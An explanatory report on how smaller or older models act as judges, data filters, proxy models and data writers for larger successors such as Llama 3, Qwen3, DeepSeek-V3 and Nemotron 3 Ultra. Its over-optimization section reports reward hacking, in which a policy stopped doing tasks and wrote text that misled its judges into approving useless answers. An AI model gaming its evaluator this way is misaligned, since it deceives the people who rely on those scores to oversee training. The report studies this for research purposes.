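Replacing the 1.7B judge with the untrained 32B one raised the policy's score by three points when the judges didn't have the answer, but by only half a point when they did. Extra information can therefore make up for most of the difference in size, as people's rankings did when they were used to train InstructGPT's small reward model.

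### When size and skill matter

A judge that is given the correct answer must still recognize it when it is written in another form. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4B policy using a 1.5B checking model that other researchers had trained to decide whether two answers match. On problems with mostly short, numerical answers, the small checker worked almost as well as a 120B model. The policy's average score across several mathematics and science tests rose from 13.3 to 29.9 with the small checker and to 30.5 with the large one.

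The same team then used problems whose answers are matrices, equations and other complicated expressions. The policy reached 31.8 with the 120B judge, but with the 1.5B checker it fell to 9.5, below its score before training.

The 1.5B checker looked much better when the team tested it separately. It agreed with human labels in 82.7% of 168 difficult comparisons, while the 120B model agreed in 95.2%. Moderate differences in a judge's accuracy can evidently have a large effect on the policy. But a general-purpose 4B model agreed in 92.3% of cases, so the checker's failure may have been due more to its training than its size.

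In the main study, too, a reward model's size did not reliably predict how much it improved the policy. An 8B Llama 3.1 judge barely improved the 1.7B policy, raising it to 35.7%, while a 1.7B Qwen3 judge identical to the policy improved it more. Three 7B or 8B reward models that output a single number brought the policy to between 29.8% and 36.1%. One was a Skywork model that the researchers chose because it led a public ranking of reward models.

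The judge also had to suit the policy it was training. With an untrained 32B judge, the 1.7B policy scored 41.9%. Its score rose to 43.4% when the team trained the judge on the policy's own answers, but fell slightly, to 41.1% or 40.4%, when the team trained the judge on another model's answers. This is a practical reason to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, whatever the reward model's size.

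Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to train the 1.7B model as a judge of its own answers. Its accuracy hardly improved, and the policy did slightly worse when trained with this judge than with the untrained version. The same method made the 32B judge about ten percentage points more accurate. The researchers concluded that the reward model should be substantially more capable than the policy. However, their main evidence comes from a very small policy, and a 1.7B model may be too weak to learn the task. The result doesn't show that a 100B reward model would fail to train a 500B policy.

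*RANGER* (2026) offers another sign that a reward model needs a minimum level of capability. It uses a language model to score the steps of an agent that searches a graph for information. With an 8B judge, the trained agent did worse than an existing method. A 24B judge produced much better results, and a 128B judge improved on them only marginally. The 8B judge was the most generous and the 128B judge the strictest. If the small judge had been equally generous to every step, a group-relative algorithm would have cancelled out the difference. *RANGER* also raises the more harmful possibility that small models give high scores by mistake and the agent learns to seek out those mistakes.

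The benefit of a larger judge levels off in both *RANGER* and *QUBRIC*. The size at which it levels off probably depends on the task, because assessing a long proof takes more ability than checking whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonding.

### What happens when the policy exploits the judge

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it works in training, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including ones the reward model has overrated. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution centered on zero. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is error.

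In this simple picture, choosing higher scores still improves quality, but quality rises more slowly than the scores. Quality can fall if the policy learns a feature that raises the score but makes the answer worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. The policy's reward keeps rising after further training has begun to do harm.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimized policies against those reward models. As the policies trained, their scores from the reward models kept rising, but their gold-standard scores eventually started to fall.

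Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters to predict its scores, then used these judges to train three policies with 4B to 8B parameters, so some judges were smaller than the policies they trained.

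The first group of judges gave scores without reasoning. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from these judges, but the gold standard's scores showed severe reward hacking in every policy by the end. With larger judges, the gold-standard score generally peaked higher and declined later. Even the 14B judge, which was larger than any of the policies, didn't prevent the decline, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

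Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still work under this kind of optimization. The judges in the newer experiment had better labels, from a much stronger model, and still failed. A small reward model trained on weak labels therefore seems less likely to succeed.

The second group of judges, with 4B and 8B parameters, learned to copy the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores. At first they seemed to solve the problem, because the gold standard gave the policies higher and higher scores, with a sharp rise after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But the researchers read the answers of the best-performing policy, an 8B Llama model, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across 100 examples, it consistently wrote text that misled the judge into approving a useless answer.

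The same answers misled the gold standard, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. They also misled OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge on Arena-Hard, where the 8B policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. From the scores alone, a 4B judge would appear to have trained an 8B policy to write better than leading commercial models.

Tests on a fixed set of answers did little to predict either failure. A 14B judge that scored without reasoning, but used rubrics written by the gold standard, reached an agreement of 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. An 8B judge that reasoned reached 89.3. Policies trained with the 14B judge ended up with low scores from the gold standard, while those trained with the 8B judge ended up with high ones. The judge with slightly higher agreement was therefore easier to exploit, as measured by the gold standard,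 which could also be exploited.

Differences in the rubrics and the amount of training may explain why rubrics failed here but worked well in *QUBRIC*. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the questions to make them easier to grade and judged each criterion separately. They trained their instruction-following policy for 60 steps, while Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200. A 32B judge that matches a 235B one over 60 steps might not do so over a much longer run.

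*QUBRIC* also tests a small reward model more directly. For comparison, the researchers trained their 32B policy with a reward model from the Skywork series, whose largest models have 8B parameters. The policy's answers quickly grew so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits, and its score on hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought that score back to 71.4, but the creative writing score was still 42.3, down from 51.6. The reward model was at most a quarter of the policy's size, but it also gave a single number without reasoning or a rubric, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from its size.

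A larger reward model can also have unwanted side effects. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a judge seven times its size, the policy's responses still grew longer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this from reward hacking, because most of the extra length was in the policy's private reasoning, which was not part of the judge's input. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers shorter than others in the same group, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

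Recent experiments also rely less on the KL penalty that OpenAI used to keep its policy close to the starting model, so more depends on the quality of the judge. The coefficient was 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.001 in both *QUBRIC* and the Meta study of judge pairings, though these numbers aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it didn't improve their results, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* also describes training without one.

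None of these studies reproduces the gap in InstructGPT, where the policy was 29 times as large as its reward model. The closest pairing is a 1.7B judge with 7B and 8B policies, where judges without reasoning failed, as they did at every other size. Making the judge larger than the policy does not guarantee safety, since an 8B policy learned to mislead a 120B judge it had never trained against.

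## How do small classifiers and test models choose what large models learn from?

Developers that disclose the size of their reward models now mostly use large ones, but they still select pretraining text with models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the one they are training. The main reason is that a quality classifier may have to score trillions of tokens of web text, while a reward model only has to score the policy's answers.

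### How Llama 2 helped select Llama 3's training text

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes how an older model helped select text for a newer one:

1. Meta collected a set of cleaned web pages, wrote a description of the quality it wanted, and had Llama 2's chat model decide whether each page met it.
2. It trained DistilRoBERTa, a language model with about 82 million parameters, to predict Llama 2's decisions.
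3. It ran DistilRoBERTa on every document to get a quality score, which it could use to choose text for pretraining.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405B parameters, about 4,900 times as many as DistilRoBERTa. Its pretraining took almost 50 times as much computation as the largest Llama 2's, so Llama 2, the original judge, was also weaker than Llama 3. DistilRoBERTa learned from a far larger model, which is ordinary distillation. Only the last step, in which DistilRoBERTa helps choose Llama 3's training data, goes from a weaker model to a stronger one.

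Meta built similar classifiers to find pages containing mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with prose. It used another classifier, based on Llama 2, to rank pages in languages other than English.

The paper presents the quality classifiers as experiments and doesn't say how much text each one removed. Meta (2024) was more definite when it announced the first Llama 3 models. It wrote that it had used Llama 2 to produce training data for Llama 3's classifiers because earlier Llamas were "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data", but it gave no figures for how good they were.

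### Why Llama 2 didn't score every page itself

At about two operations per parameter for each token, the cost of scoring 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's training set, is easy to estimate:

| Task | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with an 82M classifier | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Less than 0.01% |
| Scoring with a 70B model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | About 5.5% |
| Training the 405B model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

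The 70B figure is only an illustration. The largest Llama 2 had 70B parameters, but Meta doesn't say which size it used as a judge.

Both estimates are also too low, because a filter has to score the pages it rejects as well as those it keeps. If it rejects nine pages in ten, it has to score 150 trillion tokens to keep 15 trillion. Filtering with the 70B model would then take more than half as much computation as training the 405B model, while filtering with the small classifier would still take less than 0.1%.

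A larger model doesn't necessarily select better training text. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM built a web dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. IBM chose fastText, a very simple text classifier, partly because earlier research had found that a fastText classifier trained on carefully chosen examples could select better training text than a language model asked whether each page was helpful.

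### Earlier filters relied on people's choices

OpenAI had already used a much simpler filter for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes it as a logistic regression classifier, which adds up a weight for each word on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a curated collection of web pages called WebText from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

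OpenAI did not simply keep every page above a fixed score. For each page it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. This works out as:

probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−α)

A page that scores 1 always stays in the dataset. If α were 3, a page scoring 0.5 would have about a 30% chance of staying in, and a page scoring 0 would have a 12.5% chance. OpenAI chose α to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

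*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) later rebuilt this filter, and the copy was 91.7% accurate at telling the curated sources from ordinary web pages. A filter that labeled every document ordinary would have scored about 69%, because that share of the test documents were ordinary pages. The accuracy figure also measures how well the filter recognizes a text's source rather than its quality, so a high score for an excellent page from an obscure website would count as a mistake.

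In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages. They discarded every page that the classifier did not label as a reference. The remaining text supplied 67% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models, which had up to 65B parameters.

In both cases the labels came from choices people had already made, such as which pages to cite in Wikipedia. For Llama 3, Meta also used an older model, Llama 2, to judge whether documents met written criteria. Llama 2 was closer to a weak supervisor in the full sense, because it had no correct labels to work from. Meta did have a separate check on its judgments, since it ran experiments to compare different ways of filtering.

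### What quality classifiers get wrong

Filtering usually helps, but the gains can be modest. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained 1B-parameter models on Chinese web text. Average accuracy across 13 tests was 40.2% without quality filtering, 41.9% with a classifier trained on Chinese, and 42.4% with one trained on many languages.

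The same team found that selecting French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic produced a better model than using a classifier trained on French. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier was detecting meaning or formatting that good sources share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles.

They also tried a classifier trained on Romance languages other than French. Its ranking of French pages had a correlation of 0.71 with the French classifier's ranking, compared with 0.88 for the Nordic one. They suggested that closely related languages might interfere with one another. But the classifier trained without French had also learned from a different set of good examples, which alone could explain the gap.

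Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how style affects classifier scores. They had a 72B model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while preserving the information. They then scored both versions with three 110-million-parameter classifiers, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages. The scores run from 0 to 5, and a common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

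After rewriting, the average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers showed larger increases. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages passed the cut-off only after rewriting. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Some rewritten pages may have deserved higher scores because they were clearer, but the consistent rise suggests that the classifiers give higher scores for an encyclopedic style as well as for educational content.

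Some of the error came from the larger model that had labelled the classifiers' training data. The researchers asked people to rate 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to a Llama model. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The sample was not typical, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. But the experiment shows how a small classifier can learn a larger model's errors and apply them to far more text than the larger model labelled.

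A strict filter can also leave too little text. According to Gohari and colleagues at IBM, recent datasets that rely on a single quality classifier discard around 90% of their data. They combined several classifiers with measures such as readability, and kept about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result scored 2.73 percentage points higher on 11 benchmarks than models trained on the original collection.

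For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used the classifier's scores to decide whether to keep a page and how many times to repeat it. If a developer needs 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion, a simple filter would take the best-scoring quarter. The Olmo team got better results by including several copies of the top 5% and single copies of enough other pages to reach the total. They allowed up to seven copies of a page in the final dataset, so a page the classifier badly overrates can appear seven times.

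Simple rules and the removal of duplicates reduced Olmo 3's web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion before the classifiers sorted them by quality and topic. That sorting kept about a third of them, or 3.15 billion.

### Choosing the mixture with small trial models

Developers must also decide how much of the training data should be code, mathematics, encyclopedia articles or ordinary web pages, which quality scores alone don't determine. Trying many mixtures on a full-sized model would cost too much, so they train small proxy models on different mixtures instead.

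Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, gave an early and clear demonstration at Google DeepMind and Stanford. They used 280M models to choose the mixture for an 8B model:

1. They trained a small reference model on the dataset's default mixture.
2. They trained a proxy model of the same size, and kept increasing the share of any source on which it was doing worse than the reference model.
3. They averaged the shares over the whole of this second run and used the result to train the 8B model.

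The second step depends on excess loss, which is the proxy's prediction error on a source minus the reference model's error. Some text is hard for any model to predict, so a high error alone doesn't show that more training would help. If the reference model predicts a source well and the proxy doesn't, the proxy probably has something left to learn from it. At each step, the method updates the shares by the rule:

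new share ∝ old share × e^(excess loss)

If one source has an excess loss of 0.2 and another has none, the first source's share grows by about 22% relative to the second's.

On The Pile, a public dataset, the new mixture raised the 8B model's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The model needed 75,000 training steps, instead of 200,000, to reach the accuracy it had with the default mixture. The two small training runs took 8% as much computation as the large one.

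A person would probably not have guessed the chosen mixture. General web pages rose from 11% to 61% of the data, and scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Wikipedia's share also fell, yet the large model became better at answering questions based on Wikipedia.

For Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on one data mixture and used their results to predict how a large model would do on it. It repeated this for other mixtures, then trained a larger model on the most promising one and tested that model on benchmarks. About half of the tokens in the final mixture were general knowledge, a quarter were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code, and 8% were in languages other than English.

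The Olmo 3 team used much smaller trial models, with 30 million parameters each. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the method. They trained many of these models on different mixtures and measured how much probability each one gave to the correct answers on a set of tasks. They then fitted a formula for each task:

predicted error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the different kinds of text, and the trial runs determine c and the values of a. A computer can then search for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error.

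The search also has to limit repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text but 40% of the best predicted mixture, a model trained on as many tokens as the available text contains would be trained on the same code eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore capped each kind of text's share of the mixture based on how much of it they had.

Olmo 3's developers generally trained five trial models for each kind of text, or about 120 for the 24 topics in their web data. By a rough estimate, that many runs take less than 0.01% of the computation needed to pretrain the 32B model.

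### Results that do not carry over

A trial model is only useful if larger models would rank the options in roughly the same order. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small models and 1B models on the same mixtures. With 30M trial models, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. With 1M models it fell to 0.73, which the team considered too unreliable. The recommended size in an earlier method was 1M, but the team found from its public code that the models were closer to 15M.

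The largest models in these tests had 1B parameters, while the largest Olmo 3 model has 32B. At 1B, models trained on the chosen web mixture had a lower average error over 54 tasks than models trained on the data in its natural proportions, though they did slightly worse on 13 of the tasks.

Relying too heavily on the predictions also made results worse. When the team trained 1B models, the mixture with the lowest predicted error was not the best. They got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions, even though this raised the predicted error. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in InstructGPT's training.

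The size of the proxy model can also change the resulting data mixture. When Xie and colleagues used a 1B proxy instead of the 280M one, the method increased the share of a different collection of web text the most. They suggested that several quite different mixtures may work about equally well.

Meta reports a clearer case of a small model's gains not carrying over to a large one. To judge the value of small datasets, it trained a half-trained 8B Llama 3 model on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, while steadily lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model, to zero. In a related experiment, Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of training. The 8B model's scores improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but the 405B model's improvement was negligible. Meta suggests that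 the larger model could already reason well enough without such specific practice.

Tests on small models can overstate the value of data that teaches something a large model would learn anyway. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes how NVIDIA tested new data for a 550B model on a partly trained version of its 30B Nano model. Adding legal text and exercises raised the 30B model's average on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Adding factual questions raised its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40.2 to 50.2. Neither result shows how much the 550B model gained from the same data.

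Developers use the same approach for fine-tuning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting NVIDIA's 120B Nemotron 3 Super to the Welsh language and British culture. Before training the large model, Drayson tried different data mixtures on a 4B model from the same family. Adding Welsh conversations raised the 4B model's score on a Welsh knowledge test from 29.25% to 37.5%, but its score for following precise instructions was 76.9%, down from 83.7% before any fine-tuning.

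Drayson responded by adding more instruction-following data to the final mixture. The 120B model then improved on both tests, by 5.25 points in Welsh and about one point in following instructions. Tests of the small model had revealed a possible problem, but it's unclear whether the extra data solved it or the larger model would have avoided it anyway. Drayson also changed other training settings between the 4B runs and warns against treating them as controlled experiments.

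### What developers disclose

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's quality classifier using explanations from a Reddit forum and three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations as examples of good text. Pages that resemble a chatbot's answers therefore probably score well. The team also used the 4B and 12B versions of Google's Gemma 3 to find and remove documents containing private information.

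*Nemotron 3 Ultra* divides web text into quality levels and refers readers to earlier publications for the method. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says it filtered out templated and automatically generated web pages for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In its account of the training data, DeepSeek doesn't say whether it used a classifier for this or how it chose the data mixture.

| Model | Largest size | Models that helped select its data |
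|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175B | Linear classifier |
| LLaMA (2023) | 65B | Linear classifier |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405B | 82M classifier taught by Llama 2, small trial models, half-trained 8B model |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32B | fastText classifiers, 30M trial models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550B | Partly trained 30B model |
| Jupiter-N (2026) | 120B | 4B model, for fine-tuning data |
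| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | 1.6T | Not stated |

### Is selecting text a form of supervision?

A quality classifier never supplies the right answer during pretraining, which is simply the document's next token. It only affects how often the document appears, as the quantity that training minimizes shows:

loss = −sum over documents of w(d) × log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability the model assigns to document d, and w(d) is the number of copies of d in the training data. For Olmo 3's web pages, w ranges from 0 for a discarded page to 7 for some of the highest-scoring pages.

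A classifier's mistakes therefore affect the large model differently from the wrong labels in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, which the student could learn to repeat. The large model loses whatever it would have learned from a page the classifier wrongly rejects, and it may learn the errors of the page's author when the classifier wrongly keeps one. Training does not reward the large model for imitating the classifier in either case, so an 82M model can select text for a 405B model without limiting it to the smaller model's abilities.

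Selection still influences what the large model tends to write. If a document is included w times, a model that fitted its training data perfectly would produce it with a probability proportional to its original frequency times w. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar ideal result, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In this idealized sense, including w copies of a document is equivalent to giving it a reward of β × log w. Seven copies correspond to a reward of about 1.9β, and discarding the document corresponds to an infinitely negative reward.

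In practice, a filter is harder for the model being trained to exploit than a reward model, because it scores existing pages rather than the model's own answers. But people who write web pages can still exploit a filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could word harmful pages to pass it.

Trial models are further from being supervisors, because developers don't use them to judge anything. Chen and colleagues tested their 30M-parameter models against answers already known to be correct, many written by people, so the outside information came from the answers. DoReMi is closer to supervision because it sets the data mixture using only the small models' prediction errors, without a benchmark to correct them.

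Llama 2's role in selecting Llama 3's data most resembles the safety experiments, because the quality judgments were its own and a stronger model learned from the result. But nobody knows which pages a perfect judge would have selected or how well a 405B model trained on them would have performed. Without that performance figure, the strong ceiling, it is impossible to calculate how much of the performance gap Meta's method recovered.

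## How do earlier models write and grade training data for their successors?

Llama 2 helped choose Llama 3's pretraining text. In post-training, models, usually earlier versions of Llama 3, wrote most of the fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this process in unusual detail, including two attempts that went wrong at first.

### Six rounds of Llama 3

Meta repeated the same cycle six times:

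1. Annotators talked to the current models, compared answers from two of them, and marked how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better answer to improve it.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far.
3. The latest chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked the best one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers, along with other synthetic data and a small amount of material that people had prepared.
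5. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The resulting model could write answers for the next round.

The writer in step 3 was usually the best version from the previous round. For programming, Meta used a code expert, a branch of Llama 3 that it had trained on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. These writers were older than the model they helped to train, but Meta doesn't say whether they were also smaller. They weren't the only source of supervision, because every round added new human judgments through the reward model. As the models improved, Meta also gave them more complex prompts.

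Meta used earlier versions of its model, which could process only short documents, to train the final model to handle long ones. It split long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. During training, the new model had to answer the same questions using the whole document. The earlier version could supply good answers because it needed to read only a chunk at a time. Meta got the best results across short and long tasks when this data made up just 0.1% of the mixture.

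Some of the models used to prepare training data were certainly smaller than the one being trained. Meta fine-tuned the 8B Llama 3 to label every training example by topic, both broadly ("mathematical reasoning") and narrowly ("geometry and trigonometry"). It used the 70B model to measure each prompt's difficulty by counting the separate intentions in it. Like the pretraining filters, these models influenced which examples the 405B model learned from but didn't write the answers.

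### Two methods that went wrong

Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade programming answers, with one point for correct code and one for good style. Meta kept only answers that earned both points. The next model then did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta fixed this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they earned both points.

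For other data, Meta used a more lenient rule, keeping an example if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or a Llama 3 grader gave it full marks. The two scores often disagreed, and in an internal test, accepting examples that met either standard found the most good ones.

The other failure came from training the 405B model on its own programming answers, which didn't help and sometimes made it worse. The 8B and 70B models had improved significantly when trained on a larger model's answers, but there was no larger Llama to write answers for the 405B model.

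A short calculation shows why a model might gain nothing from its own unfiltered answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ stand for the change in the parameters that would most increase a quantity. If the model samples its own answers and trains on all of them, the average change is:

Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so training can't make every answer more likely. On average the updates cancel out and leave only random noise. If training uses only answers that pass a check, the updates no longer cancel, and passing answers become more likely. This calculation doesn't fit Meta's case exactly, because Meta fine-tuned from the pretrained model and doesn't say how much it filtered the answers in these first experiments.

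Meta's solution was to run the code:

1. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, then tried to solve them.
2. Software tools checked each solution for errors such as invalid syntax or variables without a value.
3. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, and Meta ran them together with the solution.
4. If anything failed, Llama 3 received the error messages and tried again.
5. Meta kept only the dialogues in which the code finally passed every check.

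Llama 3 generated about a million coding dialogues by writing solutions, testing them and correcting the failures. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The check was only partly independent, because Llama 3 also wrote the tests and could change them to fit the code after a failure. If a solution and its tests reflected the same misreading of the problem, the wrong solution could still pass.

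### Why the predecessor does not set the limit

A filter can make training data much more accurate than the model that wrote it. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a test passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the test passes 40 correct ones and 3 of the 60 wrong ones. The resulting data is 40/43, or about 93%, correct. In general:

share correct = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

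Here p is the share of answers the writer gets right, a is the share of correct answers that pass, and b is the share of wrong answers that pass. The same test does much less for difficult questions:

| Writer's accuracy | Answers that pass | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 99% |
| 40% | 43% | 93% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |

The middle column also suggests how Meta's code filter could lose difficult prompts. If half the prompts were of the 80% kind and half of the 5% kind, the difficult prompts would supply only about 11% of the filtered data, even though the test never rejects a correct answer.

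More attempts can recover some of these prompts. At 5% accuracy, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in 10 independent attempts and 79% in 30. But more wrong answers also pass the filter, so the filtered data would still be only about half correct.

The result also depends on whether the check makes different mistakes from the writer. If a judge makes the same mistakes and passes half of the wrong answers, data from a writer that is right 40% of the time comes out only 57% correct. Meta reduced this risk by giving the judge something to compare answers with. It used this method to produce about 1.2 million dialogues about explaining, documenting and debugging code. For example, Llama 3 would write documentation for a real piece of code, then try to recreate the code from the documentation alone. It then graded the result against the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring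 examples.

Filtering can only select from the answers the earlier model writes, so the successor's extra ability has to come from somewhere else, often better pretraining. The clearest disclosed case of an older, smaller model writing some of the fine-tuning data is in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters, wrote answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, compared with 21 billion for DeepSeek-V2.5.

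V3 did considerably better than V2.5, the model that had written its examples. In automated comparisons of open-ended conversation, V3 scored 85.5 to V2.5's 76.2 on Arena-Hard and 70.0 to 50.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. On SimpleQA, it scored 24.9 to V2.5's 10.2. V2.5's ability therefore didn't limit V3's, but the scores don't isolate the reason, because V3 also learned from specialist reasoning models and went through reinforcement learning with a reward model built from its own fine-tuned versions.

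Developers can also limit how much a successor imitates its predecessor. Alibaba's Qwen team used an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write the first worked solutions for training its Qwen3 flagship (Qwen, 2025). The team used as few examples and training steps as it could at this stage, to teach basic reasoning patterns without limiting what the model could learn later. It then trained the flagship with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

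### What other developers disclose

Qwen used earlier models at more stages than DeepSeek did. For pretraining, the team used one Qwen2.5 model to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 models, including versions for mathematics and code, generated trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The full pretraining set contained 36 trillion tokens. Qwen's report doesn't give the sizes of the models that generated this data or the exact amount they generated.

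DeepSeek, by contrast, pretrained V3 only on plain web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Web pages can contain model-written text, so this means only that DeepSeek didn't add such text deliberately. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek later filtered out mass-produced pages to guard against model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when successive models learn from one another's output.

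For Qwen3's post-training, the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed problems whose answers would be hard to check and problems it could solve without step-by-step reasoning. A weaker model is well suited to filtering out easy problems, because a stronger model will probably learn little from problems the weaker one can solve easily. The code graders for Llama 3, by contrast, caused trouble by removing difficult material.

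Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded Qwen3's responses during reinforcement learning, on tasks where it had a reference answer to compare them with. It had fewer total parameters than the 235B Qwen3 flagship but used more than three times as many per token. It was probably the weaker model overall, since the flagship's pretrained version beat its own on all 15 benchmarks the team used.

DeepSeek has moved away from separate graders. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek-V4 scores its own answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains both its answering and its judging at the same time. Where *DeepSeek-V4* describes the pretraining data and specialist training, it doesn't name an earlier model as a writer of training text.

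NVIDIA relied heavily on other developers' models to train the 550B Nemotron 3 Ultra, as it had when it used Mixtral for Nemotron-4 340B. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* names several that were smaller than the 550B model. A 30B Qwen3 model turned facts from Wikipedia articles into questions for pretraining, and a 235B Qwen3 model wrote 5.4 million summaries of legal cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote about 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems, and NVIDIA filtered the solutions by rejection sampling. For mathematics, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is larger than Nemotron 3 Ultra at 671B, and a variant of it.

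The smallest helper model was a translation model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Ultra's size. NVIDIA used it to translate examples of safe behavior from English into six languages. It checked the translations by translating them back into English, comparing them with the originals, and removing the 10% to 15% that had changed most. The small model didn't have to generate safe responses itself, because the English examples already contained them.

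NVIDIA used a stricter check for programs that run on its graphics chips. Language models wrote several candidates for each task, and NVIDIA rejected those that failed to compile or gave wrong numerical results. It then ran the rest and kept the fastest. Speed is easy to measure, so even a model that rarely produces fast code can supply good examples.

A preliminary version of a model can also help improve the training data for the final version. *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, describes fine-tuning a 314B model once just to find out where it failed. The developers identified the decisions that had led to failed tasks, created similar situations, and collected corrected actions. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the improved data, instead of continuing from the preliminary version's parameters.

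| Model | Helper | Helper's job | Older or smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Earlier versions of Llama 3 | Writing answers and questions, grading code | Older, sizes not stated |
| Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 8B | Labelling topics | Smaller |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | DeepSeek-V2.5 236B | Writing non-reasoning answers | Both |
| Qwen3 235B | Qwen2.5 models | Writing pretraining text | Older, sizes not stated |
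| Qwen3 235B | Qwen2.5 72B | Filtering problems, grading answers | Both, but used more parameters per token |
| Qwen3 235B | QwQ-32B | Writing worked solutions | Both, but used more parameters per token |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | Qwen3 30B and 235B, gpt-oss-120b | Writing questions, summaries and code | Both |
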